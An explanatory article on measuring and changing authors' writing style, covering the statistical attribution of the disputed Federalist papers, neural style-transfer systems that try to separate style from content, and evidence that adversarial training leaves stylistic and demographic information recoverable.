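# Changing an author's writing style with neural networks, to hide, forge or identify the writer

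## What is an author's style, and what can be done with it?

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, mostly used to find out who wrote a text. In text style transfer, a computer program rewrites a text in a different style while keeping what it says. Neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now do most of this rewriting. Both fields depend on the habits that a writer carries from one text to the next. Measuring those habits can help identify an anonymous author, and changing them can help the author stay anonymous or make a text look like someone else's work.

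### Habits that a computer can count

A writer can express the same thought in many ways and over the years comes to prefer some of them. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023), a survey of the field, describes style as the lasting pattern that results from a person's vocabulary, favourite grammatical structures and way of laying out an essay. Nobody can observe the whole pattern, so researchers estimate it from the writing samples they have.

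The most useful stylistic habits are ordinary ones, such as how often a writer uses function words, the small words that hold a sentence together. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), a stylometric study of the novel, lists articles, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions and pronouns as function words. No authoritative list exists, and many researchers use the 100 or 200 most common words in their texts. Everyone needs these words whatever the subject, so their rates depend little on topic, and they are so common that even a modest text contains plenty of data. As an example of a rare word, Patrick Juola, a computer scientist at Duquesne University, gave the website Priceonomics "rooster", which he put at about one word in a million, so an investigator could wait months for a suspect to write it.

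An author's habits also show in units smaller or larger than a word. A character four-gram is a run of four characters, including spaces and punctuation, so "upon it" contains "upon", "pon ", "on i" and "n it". Counts of these runs capture spelling, word endings and punctuation without any analysis of grammar. Sentence structure and mistakes can also reveal an author's style. Wang points to an anonymous company review whose writer left out the "of" in "a total value 3 billion dollars".

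These habits still distinguish writers who cover the same subject. In a Dutch experiment that Wang recounts, Baayen and colleagues asked eight students of similar education to write nine pieces each on set topics, covering fiction, argument and description. Given a text by one of two students, the researchers' method identified the writer more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

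### The disputed Federalist papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison wrote the Federalist papers, unsigned essays meant to persuade New York to ratify the United States Constitution. Later lists from Hamilton's side and Madison's side attributed the same twelve essays to different men. The two wrote in the same ornate style, and in a 1941 count Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59.

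Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, counted individual words instead. They distrusted words such as "war", whose rate rises and falls with the subject of an essay. The best discriminator they found was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times in every thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. *An Accessible Python based Author Identification Process*, a later reworking of the problem in modern software, also gives rates for the disputed essays:

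| Uses per 1,000 words | Hamilton | Madison | Disputed essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upon | 3.012 | 0.161 | 0.112 |
| on | 3.037 | 6.817 | 7.077 |
| while | 0.291 | 0 | 0 |
| whilst | 0.008 | 0.277 | 0.337 |

"Upon" appears in every one of Hamilton's essays, in about a fifth of Madison's and in two of the twelve disputed ones.

Such rates can be used as evidence of who wrote a text. Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words never uses "upon". At their usual rates, Hamilton would have used it six times on average and Madison a third of a time. If the uses fall at random at a steady rate (a Poisson distribution), the chance of finding none is e^(−6), or about 0.0025, for Hamilton and e^(−1/3), or about 0.72, for Madison. The second is about 290 times the first, so the missing word favours Madison by about 290 to 1. A single "upon" would reduce this to about 16 to 1, because Hamilton's usual rate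 is 18 times Madison's.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then multiplies the ratio by the odds a historian held beforehand. A historian who began at 1,000 to 1 for Hamilton would still favor him after the missing "upon", at about 3.5 to 1. Overturning a belief that strong takes evidence from more words, so Mosteller and Wallace multiplied together the ratios for thirty.

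The steady-rate assumption makes the odds too large, because a writer's rate for a word drifts from one piece to the next. Mosteller and Wallace therefore also used the negative binomial, a distribution that allows for this drift. For one essay by Hamilton, the choice of distribution changed the odds by a factor of about 22,000. With the more cautious negative binomial, they still attributed all 98 of their texts of known authorship correctly, and all twelve disputed essays to Madison. The weakest result was for No. 55, with odds of a little over 200 to 1 for Madison, because it contains few of the words that distinguish the two writers.

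Their simpler companion analysis illustrates a problem for all later methods, which usually do worse on new texts than on the texts used to build them. They chose and weighted words on half of the known texts, then tested the result on the other half, where the gap between the two men shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5. Words they had marked as possibly tied to subject matter lost most of their power to tell the two men apart, while "upon" lost none.

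### Attribution and verification

All these odds compare only Hamilton and Madison. Authorship attribution is the task of deciding who wrote a text. The Federalist problem is its closed-set form, in which the investigator has a list of candidates and assumes that the author is on it. In the open-set form there is no such list. Authorship verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two texts have the same author. An attributor is any system, statistical or neural, that does either task.

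Closed-set attribution assumes that the true author is among the candidates. If Thomas Jefferson had secretly written an essay, a method with only Hamilton and Madison as candidates would still have named one of them, with apparent confidence. Naming a person who did not write the text is called misattribution. To reduce the risk, researchers let an attributor answer "none of these", or decline to answer when its confidence is low. They can also run a separate verification for each suspect.

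Shared authorship also makes attribution harder. When TIME reported the Federalist result in 1962, its writer wondered whether Hamilton had written the essays and Madison had edited them, striking out each "upon". *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* makes the related case that many or all of the twelve were collaborations. Word counts cannot easily rule this out, since a heavily edited text carries two people's habits. Wang's 2023 conditions for sound attribution, which fit the statistical tradition, include a single author and light editing. They also include several thousand words of known writing from each candidate, several hundred words of the questioned text, and a similar genre in both.

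Identifying an author also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In the studies that Wang surveys, a system using several hundred hand-designed measurements picked the right author from 50 candidates more than 90% of the time. A 2012 system choosing among 100,000 bloggers was right just over 20% of the time, which is too low to prove authorship but thousands of times better than chance.

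Practical cases often mix these forms. In 2013 a British newspaper asked Juola whether J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel by an unknown "Robert Galbraith". Juola compared the book with her work and that of three other British crime novelists, using features including common words and character four-grams. He estimated that a random author would match as consistently about one time in sixteen. Rowling soon admitted she had written it, but Juola told Priceonomics that he would not want to rely on such odds in a murder case.

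### The same content in different styles

Content is what a text says, and style is how it says it. Wang borrows an example from a 1999 work by Hoover, in which "We were unable to find an appropriate attendant for her" is rewritten as "We could not find the right care-giver for her" or "We were at our wits' end trying to find an appropriate attendant for her."

All three describe the same failed search. The first rewriting is plainer and replaces "attendant" with "care-giver". The second adds an idiom and a tone of exasperation, which a reader could fairly count as part of the message. The line between style and content is blurred in this way throughout the field, and measures meant to capture style often pick up subject matter as well, a fault known as content leakage. The word "war" in the Federalist papers is an early example.

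Style transfer is meant to change a text's style and keep its content, so it needs a boundary between the two. Toshevska and Gievska (2021), in *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning*, found that researchers use the word "style" for formality, politeness, genre and even sentiment. If sentiment is a style, changing "horrible staff" to "awesome staff" counts as style transfer, though it reverses what the reviewer meant. Personal style transfer, which rewrites a text in one person's style, is a narrower task and in some ways a harder one.

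The easiest way to train a rewriting system is with parallel data, which are pairs of sentences that say the same thing in both styles. Translation software learns from such pairs. People can write them on request for general styles, and paid workers wrote formal versions of informal sentences for a collection of about 110,000 pairs. For two particular authors, the pairs almost never exist, because people rarely rewrite another author's work sentence by sentence. Hired writers cannot supply them either, because their own habits would show in the result.

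The best-known exception contains 21,075 sentences from sixteen of Shakespeare's plays, each paired with a paraphrase in contemporary English. It exists only because someone paraphrased the plays line by line, and the modern half isn't in any one author's style. Researchers without such paraphrases have to use non-parallel data, which is a set of texts by each writer with no matching sentences between the sets.

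### Three tests of a transfer

A good transfer changes the style, keeps the meaning and reads fluently. To test style, researchers usually train a separate classifier and report the share of rewritten sentences that it assigns to the target style. To test meaning, they count the words and phrases that the output shares with a human-written version, or compare the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. To test fluency, they ask human readers or measure how probable the sentence is under a language model.

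Each test is easy to pass alone. A program that returns its input untouched keeps the meaning perfectly but doesn't change the style. Toshevska and Gievska describe two simple programs by Li and colleagues that fail in other ways. One returns the sentence most similar to the input from a collection in the target style. Its output has the right style and sound grammar, but may lose the meaning. The other replaces the words that mark the old style with markers from that similar sentence, which often breaks the grammar.

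The trade-off between the tests comes partly from how they are measured. Without parallel data, there is often no human-written version to compare against, so researchers compare the output with the input, and a program can score well on meaning by changing little. Average scores can also mislead. A system that copied half its sentences and replaced the other half with unrelated sentences by the target author would score about 50% on style and about 50% on meaning without one successful transfer. A fair evaluation therefore checks whether the same sentence passes all three tests. When the target is a person, the style classifier is itself an attributor, and a rewrite that passes with one attributor may not pass with another.

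### Vectors, encoders and decoders

A computer compares texts by turning each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The table of Federalist rates already holds some short ones. With only "upon" and "on", Hamilton is (3.012, 3.037), Madison is (0.161, 6.817) and the disputed essays are (0.112, 7.077). On graph paper each pair gives an arrow from the origin, and cosine distance measures how far two arrows differ in direction:

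distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow a. A distance of 0 means that the arrows point the same way, and 1 means that they are at right angles. The disputed essays are about 0.28 from Hamilton and less than 0.0001 from Madison. The distance doesn't depend on the length of the arrows, so a long text and a short one with the same proportions are at distance 0 from each other. This example makes the method look better than it is, because the two words were chosen to separate these two men. Practical vectors hold hundreds or thousands of numbers.

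Neural networks compute such vectors instead of counting words. An encoder turns a sentence into a vector, and a decoder turns the vector back into a sentence one word at a time, predicting each word from the vector and the words already produced. The two can be trained together to reproduce their input, which is attractive for style transfer because it requires no pairs of sentences that say the same thing in different styles. To change the style, designers commonly give the decoder a second vector that represents the target style. But the encoder's vector tends to carry the old style along with the meaning, so researchers have sought disentangled representations, in which style and content occupy separate parts.

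Describing a text with more numbers does not always measure its style better. *From Small to Large Language Models* (Jeong and Rockova, 2025) tested general-purpose vectors on the Federalist papers. The vectors came from language models released up to 2024, including BERT, which produces 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word. With vectors from a GPT model, the scores of Hamilton's and Madison's known essays overlapped considerably. A small statistical model that used only Mosteller and Wallace's chosen words separated the two men completely and attributed all the disputed essays to Madison. The larger models had learned to represent what texts mean, and Jeong and Rockova suggest that they miss the features that distinguish authors. Style vectors are meant to capture those features. They come from networks trained to place texts by the same author close together.

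### Hiding, forging and identifying

Obfuscation is rewriting a text so that its author is harder to identify. Wang tried a crude version on a collection of seventeen writers with about 6,500 words each. A simple attributor based on function words ranked the true author of one text first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a blind guess. Wang then used software to translate the text into German and back. Only a handful of words changed, and the true author dropped to third place. Ranking third of seventeen still offers little protection, and the attributor had not been trained on rewritten texts.

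Imitation makes a text appear to be by a chosen person, and is called forgery when the purpose is to deceive. It has a more specific target than hiding one's own style, so the imitator needs samples of the chosen person's writing. A successful forgery also harms that person, because a text they did not write is attributed to them.

A network that scores how close a rewrite is to its target style can also help identify a writer, by scoring an anonymous letter against a suspect's letters. An improvement in one use therefore tends to help the others. People hiding their identity can test their rewrites against a stronger attributor, and the builders of attributors can use a stronger rewriting system to produce more disguised texts for training.

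## Can a network separate style from content without paired texts?

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce their input. Between 2017 and 2019, several research groups tried to build autoencoders with disentangled representations, which store style and content as separate sets of numbers. A program could then encode one of Madison's sentences, replace the numbers for his style with those for Hamilton's, and decode a sentence that makes Madison's point in Hamilton's style.

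Training a network to reproduce sentences doesn't make it represent style and content separately, because a vector that mixes them works equally well. Researchers therefore added training objectives to force the two apart. Others soon found that a network can satisfy these objectives while its vectors still mix style and content.

### Matching two collections of sentences

*Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) assumes that two collections of sentences cover the same mix of content in different styles. Restaurant reviews roughly fit, since pleased and displeased customers both write about the food, the staff and the wait. The encoder turns a sentence and its style label into a content vector, and the decoder turns a content vector and a style label into a sentence. If the assumption holds, the content vectors of positive and negative reviews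 should have the same overall distribution.

Their simpler model, the aligned autoencoder, enforces this with a discriminator, a small network that learns to tell the two sets of vectors apart. The encoder is trained to make them harder to distinguish. Researchers call this adversarial training and the discriminator an adversary.

Cross-alignment applies the same adversarial training to the decoder's output. The decoder turns positive reviews into negative ones, and a discriminator compares the results with real negative reviews. Another discriminator does the same for negative reviews turned positive. Because the discriminators compare whole populations of reviews, no single rewrite needs a matching human version.

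On Yelp restaurant reviews, a separately trained classifier found the intended sentiment in 78.4% of the cross-aligned rewrites, compared with 48.3% for the aligned autoencoder. But human judges decided that only 41.5% of the cross-aligned rewrites had the opposite sentiment and otherwise the same meaning. One rewrite changed "i love the ladies here!" to "i hate the doctor here!"

Shen and colleagues also tested the method on code-breaking, under conditions that suited it better. They replaced every word in 200,000 English sentences with a code word and trained the model on these and 200,000 different, unencoded sentences. They scored the decoded text with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a text shares with a correct version. The cross-aligned model scored 57.4, the aligned autoencoder 7.2, and a translation system trained on paired sentences 97.2. Comparing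 populations can therefore recover a hidden correspondence between two collections. However, the assumption of matching content held in this test because both collections came from the same set of reviews, whereas two authors seldom write about the same things in the same proportions.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer in Text*, also used an adversary to remove style from the encoder's vector, and tried two ways of adding a new style. Their multi-decoder model has a separate decoder for each style, while their style-embedding model has one decoder and a learned vector for each style. They trained both on about 108,000 scientific paper titles and about as many technology news headlines.

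The style-embedding model kept most of the original wording but reached the target style only 27% to 60% of the time, depending on its settings. The multi-decoder model reached it 84% to 99% of the time but lost more of the content. The style-embedding model rewrote the headline "luxury fashion takes on fitness technology" as the paper title "luxury fashion algorithms on fitness technology", and the multi-decoder model rewrote it as "foreign banking carbon on fitness technology".

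### Splitting the vector in two

The adversary in these systems acts only on style, and nothing in the training specifies what content is. John, Bahuleyan and Mou (2019), in *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, added objectives for both. They divided the encoder's vector h into two parts:

h = [s; c]

The semicolon means that the two parts are joined end to end. The style part s has 8 numbers and the content part c has 128. The training data are review sentences, each labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, which is the "style" in these experiments. Training minimises a total loss that measures how badly the network is doing and has five terms.

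The reconstruction loss makes the decoder reproduce the input sentence:

J_AE = −Σ log p(x_t | h, x_1 … x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the word at position t, and p is the probability the decoder gives that word, based on h and the words before it. With natural logarithms, a correct word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.30. John and colleagues also built a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a range of likely vectors for each sentence instead of a single one. The decoder works from a random draw within that range, and a further penalty keeps the ranges close to a standard bell curve. Nearby vectors then tend to decode into similar sentences, which helps when the program combines an s and a c that never occurred together.

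The style classifier predicts the sentiment from s alone. Its loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The classifier and the encoder both train to reduce this loss, so s comes to contain the sentiment. But c could still contain the sentiment too, and the decoder might then ignore any new s.

The style adversary deals with this. It is another classifier, and it predicts the sentiment from c. Training first improves the adversary's predictions without changing the encoder. It then holds the adversary fixed and changes the encoder to make those predictions as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which adds up a term for each possible label. For two styles:

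- If the adversary gives 0.9 to positive and 0.1 to negative, H = −(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325.
- If it gives 0.5 to each, H = −(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5) = 0.693, the highest value possible.

The total loss subtracts the entropy of the adversary's prediction, so an encoder that moves the prediction from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5 lowers its loss by 0.368. The encoder gains nothing from making the adversary confidently wrong, because a prediction of 0.1/0.9 for a positive sentence has the same entropy as 0.9/0.1, which is 0.325. This is desirable because anyone could recover the sentiment from an adversary that is always wrong by reversing its answers.

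The entropy depends on this one adversary's predictions. It reaches 0.693 if c no longer contains the sentiment, but also if c contains the sentiment in a form that this adversary cannot detect at this stage of its training.

### Defining content as a bag of words

Content has no label, so John and colleagues approximated it with a bag of words, a count of the words in a sentence that ignores their order. They left out stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "was", and every word on a published list of positive and negative terms. The bag for "the soup was good and the waiter was friendly" contains "soup" and "waiter" in equal shares.

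A content classifier predicts this bag from c, and the encoder trains to help it. A content adversary predicts the bag from s, and the encoder trains to raise the entropy of its predictions. The small size of s would not be enough to keep content out, since even eight numbers can hold some information about the topic. The total loss is:

J = J_AE + 10 J_mul(s) − 1 J_adv(s) + 3 J_mul(c) − 0.03 J_adv(c)

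J_mul(s) and J_mul(c) are the losses of the style and content classifiers, and J_adv(s) and J_adv(c) are the entropies of the two adversaries. John and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on held-out sentences. The small weight on the last term may partly reflect its scale, because entropy over two styles cannot exceed 0.693, while entropy over a vocabulary of several thousand words can approach 9.

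Each small batch of sentences leads to three updates in turn:

1. The style adversary improves its predictions of sentiment from c.
2. The content adversary improves its predictions of content words from s.
3. The encoder, the decoder and the two classifiers change so as to lower J, while the adversaries stay fixed.

After training, the program can rewrite a sentence. It encodes the sentence, keeps c and discards s. In place of s it uses the average style vector of all the training sentences in the target style:

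ŝ = (sum of s over the target-style sentences) / (number of those sentences)

The decoder then produces a sentence from [ŝ; c]. To imitate a person with this method, a programmer would average the style vectors of that person's sentences. If that person writes formal letters and a casual diary, the average would fall somewhere between the two styles.

### Results on restaurant and product reviews

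John and colleagues compared their model with those of Shen and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, and with a 2018 version of the multi-decoder model by Zhao and colleagues. In the table, "changed" is the share of rewrites that a separate classifier assigned to the target sentiment. "Overlap" is the number of words the input and output share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| System | Yelp, changed | Yelp, overlap | Amazon, changed | Amazon, overlap |
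|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, style embedding | 18.2% | 0.666 | 40.0% | 0.359 |
| Shen and colleagues, cross-alignment | 78.4% | 0.209 | 60.6% | 0.024 |
| Zhao and colleagues, multi-decoder | 81.8% | 0.272 | 55.2% | 0.169 |
| John and colleagues, plain autoencoder | 88.3% | 0.549 | 72.0% | 0.354 |
| John and colleagues, variational | 93.4% | 0.473 | 82.2% | 0.196 |

The split model changed the sentiment more often than the others while keeping more of the words than either cross-alignment or the multi-decoder. The style-embedding model had the highest word overlap because it copied 24% of its inputs unchanged. Six judges, who did not know which system had produced each sentence, agreed with the ranking on Yelp. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the variational model 4.32 for changing the sentiment, 3.73 for keeping the content and 4.48 for language, compared with 3.63, 3.07 and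 3.08 for cross-alignment.

The Amazon figures are less certain. The classifier that scored the rewrites labeled only 82% of real Amazon sentences correctly. Another common measure of content, the cosine similarity between word vectors of the input and output, barely separates good rewrites from bad ones on such data. Fu and colleagues, who introduced it, found that randomly paired product reviews score 0.863. The variational model scored 0.900 on Amazon.

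When the network was trained only to reconstruct its input, swapping the style vector changed the sentiment of 10.6% of Yelp sentences. Adding the style classifier and the style adversary raised that share to 91.2%, but the word overlap was 0.171. Adding the two content objectives as well raised the overlap to 0.473 and the share to 93.4%.

The output still sometimes loses the content of the input. The variational model turned "the waitresses are friendly and helpful" into "the waitresses are rude and are lazy", which is close to ideal. But a complaint about a bed of lettuce and spinach with Italian meats and cheeses became "a huge assortment of flavors and italian food", which is positive but no longer describes the dish.

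John and colleagues also tested the separation by training new classifiers to predict sentiment from each part of the vector. On Yelp, the classifiers were right 97.4% of the time using the variational model's style part and 69.7% using its content part, while always guessing the more common sentiment would be right 60.2% of the time. John and colleagues regarded the content part as only slightly better than guessing, but this understates its accuracy on Amazon, where the style part gave 81.0%, the content part 69.3% and guessing 51.2%. The content part's gain over guessing there was about 60% of the style part's. The classifiers predicted only sentiment, so these figures do not measure how much subject matter remained in the style part.

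### Sentiment as a stand-in for style

Researchers used sentiment because the data already existed. Yelp alone had millions of reviews with star ratings, and Toshevska and Gievska note that most non-parallel collections were first made for other tasks, such as sentiment analysis. John and colleagues call sentiment a convenient starting point.

Sentiment is also an unusually easy kind of "style", because a few words express most of it and someone has already listed them. When John and colleagues removed only the stopwords from their split model's bag of words, 83.6% of the Yelp rewrites had the target sentiment. Removing the listed sentiment words as well raised this to 93.4%. Nobody has such a list for a private individual's style, and making one would require solving much of the problem in advance.

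Changing a text's sentiment also changes its message, whereas a disguised letter should still say the same thing. In *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, Pang (2019) argued that the field had in practice defined style as whatever differs between two collections of text. Pang's example is a sentence in the manner of Dickens: "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success." A person asked to modernise it might write "Oliver thought the gathering was successful". A simple autoencoder trained on Dickens and modern fiction is more likely to produce something like "Karl enjoyed the party in LA", because "Oliver" and "York" are common in Dickens and rare in modern fiction.

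The objectives of John and colleagues would conflict on such data. "Oliver" is a content word, so the content classifier lowers the loss when the content vector c records it. But the name also reveals that the author is Dickens, so the style adversary lowers the loss when c leaves it out. Changing the weights of these objectives would not teach the network that "Oliver" is content and "deemed" is style. The conflict is small for sentiment, because pleased and displeased diners write about the same dishes and the word list settles most of the remaining cases.

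A classifier that reads one short sentence at a time also gets little evidence about who wrote it. The Yelp sentences have at most 15 words, but a single word such as "awful" is enough to show their sentiment. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, so only about one in 23 of his 15-word sentences would contain it.

Even on Yelp the scores are hard to interpret. Pang compared the output of several systems with 1,000 human rewrites that had the opposite sentiment. The best system had a BLEU score of 22.5. The unchanged original sentences scored 31.4, although only 2.4% of them had the target sentiment. Reversing a review often takes only a word or two, so a copy resembles the human rewrite more than most systems' output does.

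### What a fresh classifier recovers

The style adversary is meant to show that the content vector no longer contains the style. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, checked whether it does. They trained an autoencoder of the kind that Fu and colleagues had proposed, with an adversary that predicted the sentiment from the encoder's vector. After training they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on the same task. They repeated this with different weights on the adversarial objective:

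| Weight of the adversary | Adversary's accuracy in training | New classifier's accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At the highest weight, the adversary did little better than chance, but the new classifier identified the sentiment 85.2% of the time. A classifier that read the sentences themselves scored 97.7%. At a weight of 0.1, adversarial training cut the adversary's accuracy by about 32 points without reducing the new classifier's accuracy.

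A likely reason is that the encoder and the adversary change together. The encoder only has to defeat the current adversary, which it can do by moving the sentiment into a pattern the adversary has not yet learned to detect. By the time the adversary learns that pattern, the encoder has changed again. A new classifier, by contrast, is trained on an encoder that no longer changes.

Subramanian and colleagues note that if any classifier can recover the style from a vector, the vector contains it. If one classifier fails, the style may be gone, or the classifier may be too weak or badly trained. Classifiers recovered style less accurately from the content vectors of John and colleagues, at 69.7% or below on Yelp, but a stronger classifier might recover more.

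Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found the same pattern when they tried to build classifiers that ignore an author's race, gender and age. They trained an encoder on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. Gender and age labels came from people's profiles, while race labels were estimated from location and wording. An adversary learned to predict one of these attributes from the encoder's vector, while the encoder learned to prevent this. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

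In every case the adversary ended near 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier, which they call an attacker, on the finished vectors:

| Encoder's main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention of a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention of a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
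| Mention of a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed part of the information about race and very little about gender or age. On 166,000 tweets not used in that training, the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. This case is more realistic, because the people whose texts a system handles are rarely in its training data.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, giving it more weight and using several at once. Five adversaries together gave the best result for sentiment and race, reducing the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best across all the attributes, and none removed all the information about them. They recommend testing with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data, instead of trusting the adversary's own score.

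An accuracy of 56% on one tweet is a weak signal, but the signal can add up over the many tweets in an account. If the attacker's errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same person would be right about 89% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a classifier tends to make the same mistake on one person's tweets.

The leak is probably harder to prevent in style transfer. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder only had to keep enough information to answer a yes-or-no question, while an autoencoder has to keep enough to reproduce the whole sentence, including the author's habits.

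### A limit on learning without labels

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues considered data that come from a few independent hidden factors, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. A disentangled representation would give each factor its own number. They proved that a method that sees only the data, with no labels, cannot be sure of finding such a representation unless its designers build in assumptions that happen to suit the data.

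A small case shows why. Suppose two independent hidden numbers, a for content and b for style, each follow the standard bell curve. Define two new numbers:

u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (a − b) / √2

These also follow the standard bell curve and are independent of each other, and anyone who knows u and v can work out a and b. A model built on u and v can therefore generate exactly the same data as a model built on a and b, and no amount of data is enough to tell which model is right. Yet u and v each mix style with content. If a is 1 and b changes from 1 to −1, u falls from 1.41 to 0 and v rises from 0 to 1.41, although only the style has changed. The theorem proves that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, not just those that follow the bell curve.

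Shen and colleagues had described a version of this problem a year earlier. They showed that if content vectors follow a standard bell curve in every direction, a style that only rotates them cannot be detected from the data. They also proved that two collections can be enough to recover the correspondence between styles if the content is distributed more irregularly. They therefore avoided the variational autoencoder, which pushes content vectors towards a bell curve.

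Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings affected the separation more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They ran no experiments on text.

The theorem applies only partly to the style-transfer systems, because they have labels. Every sentence in the Yelp data is labelled with its sentiment. In the small example, knowing b for each data point would be enough to tell the style direction from the mixtures. John and colleagues added a word list to define content. The proof also assumes that the hidden factors are independent, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result without that condition.

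Author labels provide less information than sentiment labels, because they record who wrote each text but not which differences between the writers are stylistic. If one novelist writes about farms and another about pop music, the author label correlates with the subject as closely as with the prose. To separate style from subject, a network needs other information, such as texts in which one author covers several topics or several authors cover the same one.

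### Rewriting without separation

Because of this leak, Subramanian and colleagues gave up on separating style from content, but not on rewriting text in a new style. They called separated representations unnecessary, but not undesirable. Their encoder may keep the old style, as long as the decoder learns to overwrite it with the new one.

The network's training has two objectives. One is denoising, in which the program drops some words from a sentence and shuffles others, and the network must restore the original from the damaged copy and the correct style label. Because the damage may have removed the words that carried the style, the decoder learns to use the label.

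For the back-translation objective, the network rewrites a sentence x in a randomly chosen style to get x′. It then learns to reconstruct x from x′ and a label for the original style. The term comes from machine translation, where text is translated into another language and back. The network in effect makes its own parallel data, pairing a machine-written sentence with a real one. Early in training, x′ has lost most of the content of x, so the label is the decoder's most useful input. As the rewrites improve, the pairs also teach the decoder to preserve content.

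On the 1,000 Yelp sentences with human rewrites, one version of this model reached the target sentiment 85% of the time with a BLEU score of 24.2, while the team's own adversarial autoencoder reached 71% and 15.7. When Subramanian and colleagues added an adversary to the new model, its accuracy on full-length Yelp reviews fell from 87% to 86%, and the BLEU score between input and output fell from 54.5 to 45.5. Removing back-translation cut that score more, to 32.8. In pairwise comparisons with an earlier system by Li and colleagues, people preferred the new model's output 54.4% of the time and the earlier system's 20.8% of the time.

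Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Autoencoders for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, also did not separate style from content. They trained an autoencoder for each style and a small network to map vectors from one style's space to the other's. Another network maps them back, and training reduces the distance between each original vector and its round-trip version. The system still uses an adversary, but to make the transferred vectors resemble real ones in the target style rather than to remove style.

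These results answer the question better for sentiment than for personal style. The attribute closest to personal style in Subramanian and colleagues' experiments was the reviewer's gender, inferred from first names. Their rewrites matched the target gender about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for unchanged text. Some rewrites of social media posts changed the content instead of the style. For example, a remark that a beard made someone look like a Viking became, in the "female" version, a remark that someone's hair made them look like a mermaid.

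Abandoning separation also has a drawback for someone who wants to hide. Back-translation favours rewrites from which the network can rebuild the original, and leaving traces of the original wording in the rewrite can make that easier. A new classifier trained on the encoder's vectors would not measure these traces, so the relevant test is whether an attributor can still name the author from the finished text.

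### Separated representations in 2025 and 2026

*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) still lists whether style and content can be separated as an open question. But the purpose of the work had begun to shift from transferring style to learning vectors that represent it. *Challenging Assumptions in Learning Generic Text Style Embeddings* (2025) describes the style vectors of the early transfer systems as a by-product, and notes that only a few projects had set out to learn such vectors for their own sake.

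*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) still separates style from content, using a variational autoencoder with an encoder for each. Its purpose is to identify authors, not to rewrite their texts. The researchers first trained the style encoder on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors, so that texts by the same author would have similar vectors. They then trained the full system on 132,000 pairs of documents, some by one author on different topics and others by different authors on similar topics. These pairs provide information about topic that author labels alone lack.

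Another network in the system judges whether two style vectors come from the same author and whether two content vectors concern similar topics, and explains each judgement in words. Unlike the adversary in John and colleagues, this network lowers the total loss when it judges correctly, so training pushes the encoders to make its judgements easier. No term directly raises the loss when the content vector reveals the author.

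In tests by Man and colleagues, separating style from content helped, but not much on the harder benchmark, PAN21. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 when the true author always ranks first among the candidates and 50 when the true author always ranks second. On Amazon reviews, the first stage of training alone scored 94.0 and the full system scored 97.0. On PAN21, the scores were 57.9 and 61.0. A 2021 system without a separate content encoder scored 60.1 on PAN21 and placed the true author in the top eight exactly as often as the new system.

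Researchers now often check with a new classifier, too. *Style or Content?* (2026) reverses Elazar and Goldberg's test by measuring how much content remains in a network trained to classify style. The method freezes the style classifier, takes its internal vectors for versions of the same passage in different styles, and trains a simple projection to match each version with its counterpart. The more often the matching succeeds, the more content the classifier has kept. This content leakage concerns anyone who identifies authors by such vectors.

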